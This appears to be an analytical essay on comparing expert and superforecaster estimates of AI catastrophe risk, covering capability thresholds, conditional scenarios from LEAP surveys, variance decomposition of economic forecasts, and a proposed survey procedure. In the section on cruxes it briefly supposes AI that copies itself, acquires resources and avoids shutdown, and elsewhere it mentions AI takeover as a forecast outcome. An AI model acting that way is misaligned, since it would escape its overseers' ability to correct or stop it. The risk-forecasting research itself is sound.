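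Under the higher threshold, the sceptics' doubt that AI could kill everyone may partly be a doubt about how powerful AI will become by 2100. Pascal, a concerned participant, asked whether the sceptics would change their minds if AI could kill everyone using less than 0.1% of its resources, and Flint agreed that this would matter. Pascal thought that AI which raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years probably couldn't do it with so few resources unless it had radical new technology, but that AI which raised output by 30% a year for longer than that probably could.

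However, a threshold of "AI that could cause the catastrophe" builds much of the conditional question into the definition, because whether an AI could defeat humanity depends on people's defences as well as on the AI. Suppose two forecasters expect the same AI systems in 2080, but only one thinks that human defences would fail against them. Only that forecaster would say that the threshold had been reached, so the two would appear to disagree about timelines although they expect the same technology on the same dates.

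Someone confident enough in human defences might think that AI would never reach the threshold, however fast it advanced. Calling that person a timeline sceptic would be misleading, because faster progress might not worry them. The definition also leaves out some of the danger. As Kim pointed out, a more powerful AI has less need to exterminate people, so its intentions would still affect the conditional factor.

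The displacement threshold has a milder version of the same problem. A sceptic who expects people to keep superhuman AI under control should give a late date for displacement, or answer "never", even if they expect such AI to arrive in 2050. The 2450 median therefore combines expectations of slow AI progress with expectations of successful control. Still, displacement is not the same as catastrophe, since some participants didn't think it would necessarily be bad, and one concerned participant put a 10% chance on AI taking over without causing extinction.

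A better threshold would be higher than the one for powerful AI but describe only what the AI can do. It might require AI to surpass humans at physical as well as cognitive tasks, or to have particular abilities, measured against today's defences. Carlsmith defines the advanced capabilities in APS relative to the present for a similar reason. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the sceptics' timelines for superintelligent AI, "suitably defined", among the questions the project left open.

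These sceptics expect AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work this century, so doubts about that don't explain their low estimates of the risk. Doubts about much stronger AI may partly explain the low estimates, but the study doesn't show how much.

### Does the choice of threshold matter?

The two groups forecast the same catastrophe, but their probabilities, 0.12% and 20%, were more than a hundredfold apart. Different definitions of AI can't have produced this total gap, because the catastrophe question didn't mention AGI, powerful AI or displacement. For the same reason, no choice of T can change either number.

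But however large the gap is, how it divides between timelines and danger depends on the threshold, as with Ann and Ben. The sceptics' 0.12% could be 90% × 0.13% with one threshold and 2% × 6% with another.

The cruxes give some indication of what evidence would bring the groups closer together. Nine of the 11 sceptics would have become more worried if, by 2030, METR or a similar organisation found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Kim's estimate would have risen from 0.02% to 5%, and Gus's from 0.5% to 5%. The model car would have made only two sceptics more worried. This suggests that the sceptics cared more about signs of dangerous AI than about general progress. But the METR finding would also be evidence of greater capability, so it doesn't fully separate danger from general progress.

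Looking beyond 2100 makes timing seem more important. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasised that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. The participants divided their forecasts of a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing, into three periods:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
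|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The sceptics expected most of the danger after 2100, while the concerned group expected nearly all of it before then. However, the wider set of outcomes includes some that the sceptics thought at least as likely as the concerned group did, even by 2100. For example, the sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable for most of humanity, perhaps through a surveillance state, compared with the concerned group's 2%. The two groups' agreement over 1,000 years therefore comes partly from adding up different outcomes.

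A late catastrophe also doesn't imply that powerful AI arrives late. A disaster in 2300 could come from AI that first became powerful enough to cause it in 2290, or from AI that was powerful enough in 2090 and stayed under control for two centuries.

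## How can the questions be asked so that the answers can be compared?

In the adversarial collaboration, nobody asked the participants how dangerous powerful AI would be if it arrived, so readers have to infer that risk from other answers. A survey can avoid this by describing a level of AI progress, asking everyone to assume it happens, and then asking how large the risk would be. Differences in the answers then can't come from different views about how likely that progress is.

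### Risk under shared scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow progress up to 2030, with AI only a capable assistant to human workers, and another assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

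| Catastrophe by | After slow progress | After rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as much as a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules.

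The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, but most of the risk comes later. In the rapid-progress scenario, nine of the ten percentage points of risk by 2100 fall after 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, panellists still have to guess what AI will be like in 2050 or 2090. Someone who expects it to become superhuman in the 2040s will probably give a higher risk than someone who expects it to stagnate, even if they agree about how dangerous any particular system would be. The 2% therefore depends partly on panellists' timeline forecasts for the 70 years after the scenario ends.

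Panellists also forecast the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. After rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100. The institute divided each person's AI risk by that person's total risk before taking the median, which avoids combining medians that come from different people. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI after rapid progress and about 30% after slow progress. Asking both questions also makes some mistakes easy to spot, such as giving an AI catastrophe a higher probability than a catastrophe from any cause.

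The shared condition can also be a test result. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the same institute, eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI systems got certain results in evaluations. A test result is less open to interpretation than a description of a whole world, but people may disagree about what it implies for AI's abilities outside the test.

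### LEAP figures that can't be multiplied

LEAP's timeline forecasts can't simply be multiplied by these risk figures, because the two refer to different events. The Forecasting Research Institute had just reported an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and multiplying this by the 10% risk after rapid progress gives 8%. But the 10% applies only if progress is rapid up to 2030. If AGI arrives in 2050, progress up to 2030 will probably have been slow or moderate.

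Multiplying the 10% by LEAP's 23% for the rapid scenario gives 2.3%, which is also wrong. The 23% is a forecast of how many panellists will choose that scenario, not a probability that it will happen. Even if it were a probability, 2.3% would leave out the risk if progress is moderate or slow. If the chances of rapid, moderate and slow progress were 23%, 49% and 28%, and the risk after moderate progress were between 2% and 10%, the total risk would be between 3.8% and 7.8%.

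The 10% can properly be multiplied by the probability that the rapid scenario itself happens by 2030. To get the total risk, a survey would also need the probability of every other scenario and the risk in each.

The panel did forecast the total risk directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave such a catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. Both figures lie between those for slow and rapid progress, as they should. This is a weak test, because any 2050 total between 1% and 5% would have passed.

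### Disagreement about progress and about its effects

Shared scenarios also let researchers measure how much of a disagreement is about AI progress. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each person estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, overall and within each scenario.

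The average economist gave rapid progress a 14% chance. The median forecast for annual US growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.0% after slow progress, 2.6% after moderate progress and 3.3% after rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues then analysed the variance of the forecasts, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Imagine choosing a scenario at random according to the group's probabilities, then choosing a forecaster, and finally drawing a growth rate from the range that this forecaster considers possible. The result varies for several reasons, and a standard theorem, the law of total variance, separates them. If Y is growth, S the scenario, F the forecaster, Var a variance and E an average, then

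Var(Y) = E[Var(Y given S and F)] + E[Var(E[Y given S and F] given S)] + E[Var(E[Y given S] given F)] + Var(E[E[Y given S] given F]).

The table lists the four terms in the same order, with their shares of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
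| Each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The last two rows together account for about 5% of the variation. Nearly all of that is each economist's own uncertainty, rather than disagreement among economists over AI progress.

To see how the last two terms work, suppose two economists agree that growth will be 4% after rapid AI progress and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 30% chance and the other gives it 10%. Both terms include the square of the two-point gap in growth, which is 4. The term for the economists' own uncertainty multiplies 4 by the average of 30% × 70% and 10% × 90%, which is 0.15, to give 0.60. The term for their disagreement multiplies 4 by the variance of the two probabilities, which is 0.01, to give 0.04. Disagreement accounts for only 6% of the total, even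 though AI progress is the only source of both their uncertainty and their disagreement.

To find out what people disagree about, Karger and colleagues set aside each person's own uncertainty and compare only two kinds of disagreement. Disagreement about what happens within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance in growth forecasts, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. About 98% of the disagreement over growth is therefore about what happens within a scenario. The results are similar for other outcomes, such as the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, where the figures are 39.7% and 0.2%.

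This contradicts a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, who had concluded that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about future AI capabilities.

The economists disagreed about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they don't expect rapid AI progress to change growth much. The published variances imply that, on average, they expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two. If they expected growth in that scenario to reach 30%, as some writers on transformative AI think possible, the same disagreement about AI progress would typically move their overall forecasts by about two points instead of less than a tenth of a point. The result therefore depends on whom Karger and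 colleagues asked, and they acknowledge that their sample may not include the people in the AI industry with the most extreme expectations.

### Different readings of the same scenario

The method assumes that everyone who forecasts growth "after rapid progress" has the same progress in mind. Suppose two economists agree that superhuman software alone would raise growth to 3%, and that adding excellent robots would raise it to 6%. One thinks the rapid scenario would still be the best match if robots lagged behind, so forecasts 3%. The other takes the scenario's description of robots literally and forecasts 6%. They agree about the economics, but the decomposition counts the three-point difference as disagreement within a scenario.

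This could easily happen because the scenarios combine research, coding, creative work and robotics, and the survey told participants that progress might be uneven and to choose the best overall match. People can also agree on the description but differ about how far AI will go beyond it. One person may imagine AI that barely qualifies as rapid, while another imagines AI that far exceeds the description.

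Karger and colleagues discuss both problems and accept that they would weaken the contrast with Cunningham, but they think the effect was limited because participants' written reasons were broadly consistent. Participants who departed from the rapid scenario mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This is reassuring, but participants may also have differed in ways they didn't think to mention.

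The analysis also misses some disagreement about AI progress because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Participants gave a full range for growth only overall and for the rapid scenario, so Karger and colleagues had to infer one combined range for the other two. If one economist is sure of slow progress and another is sure of moderate progress, they count as agreeing about AI, and any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement within a scenario.

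The effect on the growth result is probably small. The median forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart. Even if half the economists had been certain of slow progress and the other half of moderate progress, the difference would account for about 4% of the total variance, out of the 16.1% attributed to disagreement within scenarios, and the economists were much less divided than that.

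### From growth to catastrophe

The result concerns economic growth, so it can't show that people who disagree about catastrophe agree about timelines. Disagreement about AI progress will always look unimportant if the outcome being forecast changes little between scenarios. But the median LEAP expert thinks a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress.

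Variance is also a poor measure of disagreement about rare events. If half of a group puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and the other half at 20%, like the median sceptic and the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration, the group's average probability, p, is about 10%. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the variance is p × (1 − p). The two halves' estimates differ 167-fold, but that gap accounts for only 11% of the variance. The other 89% counts as people's own uncertainty.

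Variance also gives almost no weight to the difference between 0.1% and 1%, which can matter a lot when two people are trying to find out why they disagree. The attribution shares described earlier are more informative for pairs of forecasters. To calculate them, both forecasters must have answered a few matching questions.

### A procedure

The following steps would provide those answers.

1. Define one event T, with a date and a rule for deciding whether it has happened.
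2. Define one outcome C, with its own date, its cause and the amount of harm required.
3. Ask each person for the total probability of C.
4. Ask the same person for the probability of T, the probability of C if T happens, and the probability of C if T doesn't happen.
5. Calculate the total from the answers to step 4 and compare it with the answer to step 3. If they conflict, ask the person to reconsider.
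6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a higher or lower threshold for T.
7. Report the attribution share of timelines as a range across thresholds.

T should describe what AI can do instead of its effects, because those depend partly on how dangerous the AI is. T should also state whether somebody must have built, sold or used the AI. It also helps to separate cognitive from physical abilities, since forecasters often expect one to arrive long before the other.

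If C has a later date than T, the question should include a note that the risk without T includes risk from AI that arrives between the two dates. Otherwise, people may take "no T" to mean that the AI never arrives.

The total comes first so that people don't calculate it from their other answers. This order could affect the answers, so in a large survey it would be better to ask half the respondents for the total last and see whether the results differ.

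In step 4, forecasters estimate the risk *if T doesn't happen*, because this is easier to imagine than the residual risk. The residual risk is this conditional risk multiplied by the probability that T doesn't happen.

It is also worth asking people to describe, in a sentence or two, the AI they have in mind. The institute had to exclude another LEAP question, about students' use of AI, because so many panellists misread it. A trial with a few people might reveal such problems before the main survey.

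Surveys that reward accuracy need some questions that can be scored. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal suggests asking people directly how likely each scenario is, then adding two questions about the panel. The first is how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice in 2030. The second is what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if the respondent thought progress had been rapid. The institute could score the panel questions, while the direct question would record what people believe about AI.

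### A worked check

Suppose Eva gives T a 60% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if T happens and 0.2% if it doesn't. Her answers imply a total of

60% × 5% + 40% × 0.2% = 3% + 0.08%, or about 3.1%.

If she also gave a direct total of 1%, she would need to reconsider at least one of her answers. The 1% would pass the weak test because it lies between 0.2% and 5%, but the futures with T alone contribute 3%. Changing only her residual risk can't fix this, because even a residual of zero would leave the total at 3%, three times her direct answer.

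Eva could resolve the conflict in several ways. If she keeps the 1% and both risks, she has to lower her timeline factor from 60% to about 17%. If she keeps the 1%, her timeline factor and her 0.2%, she has to lower her conditional factor from 5% to about 1.5%. Or she could decide that the 1% was a hasty guess and accept 3.1%. The first change would make her much more of a timeline sceptic, and the second would make her more of a conditional optimist. Anyone who adjusted the numbers for her would therefore be deciding the question the survey is meant to answer.

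People round their answers, so a direct total of 3% or 4% would be close enough to the calculated one. If the direct total is much higher, the person may have included catastrophes that the definition of C excludes.

Karger and colleagues used similar checks. They looked for scenario probabilities that didn't add up to 100% and for overall forecasts that conflicted with the forecasts for each scenario, and gave participants a chance to revise them. The revisions changed the group's results only slightly. In the variance analysis, however, the researchers still had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because they were incoherent. Some of the incoherence may have come from the curves that the researchers fitted to the answers rather than from contradictory beliefs.

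### Adding a second threshold

Now suppose Eva accepts 3.1% and answers again for a more demanding T. Another forecaster, Dev, answers for both thresholds too.

| | Eva, lower threshold | Eva, higher threshold | Dev, lower threshold | Dev, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T happens | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Catastrophe, if T happens | 5% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, if T doesn't happen | 0.2% | 0.97% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
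| Total risk | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.55% | 0.55% |

Each person's total must stay the same because C hasn't changed. When T becomes harder to reach, the risk without T must also cover AI that meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. If Eva had repeated her 0.2%, her total would have fallen to about 2.5%, and the check would have failed. Since every future that reaches the higher threshold also reaches the lower one, the product of the two factors also can't be larger at the higher threshold, and Eva's does fall, from 3% to 2.4%.

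Eva's total risk is about 2.5 percentage points higher than Dev's. Replacing Dev's timeline factor with Eva's, first using his two risks and then using hers, shows how much of this gap is due to timelines. At the lower threshold, timelines account for 4% of the gap with his risks and 19% with hers, an average of 11%. At the higher threshold, they account for 22% and 56%, an average of 39%.

A fair report would define both thresholds and state that timelines explain about 11% of the gap at the lower one and 39% at the higher one. The average, 25%, wouldn't describe the result at either threshold. If the two shares had been similar, readers could be more confident that the result didn't depend on an arbitrary choice of T.

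### The cost of better questions

Participants in this procedure give seven probabilities, while many surveys collect only one or two. Detailed surveys already require a lot of work. Karger and colleagues' survey took eight hours on average, and they paid experts $100 an hour for up to ten hours. Of the 4,866 experts they invited, 147 (about 3%) finished. People who accept a task like this may differ from those who don't, and tired people make careless mistakes. When time is limited, it is better to use one outcome and two thresholds than to add more scenarios.

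The arithmetic can also make rough guesses look precise. Few people can tell whether they believe 0.1% or 0.2%, and a calculated risk of 3.08% is no more reliable than the answers behind it. In Eva's first set of answers, changing the 0.2% to 0.1% lowers the total by only 0.04 percentage points, so researchers need not press her for a better figure. The difference between 5% and 2% for the risk if T happens matters much more. The check can also lead people to change an answer just to make the numbers fit, so researchers should publish both the original and revised answers.

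Scenarios also go out of date quickly. Two days after the ninth wave of LEAP closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Panellists had given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The directive didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already public, but anyone answering a week later would have had it in mind. Once AI can do everything in a scenario called "slow", it no longer makes sense to ask people to assume slow progress.

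Changing the scenarios every year would keep them realistic but make it hard to tell whether people had changed their minds. One solution is to ask the same people both the old question and its replacement for a few rounds.

Keeping scenarios fixed for a while has already been useful. LEAP included a shorter version of the economic survey in February 2026, and its panellists gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than Karger and colleagues' participants had, but forecast much the same economic effects. Because the two surveys used the same scenarios, the difference can be traced to expectations about AI progress, though it may partly reflect the different people who took part.

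AI systems could make it cheaper to repeat the questions often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has several AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The models can answer for many dates and levels of harm, which would tire a person. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Even excellent AI forecasts wouldn't explain why two people disagree, because that depends on what those people believe. AI could still help by testing the wording of questions and pointing out inconsistent answers while people fill in the survey.
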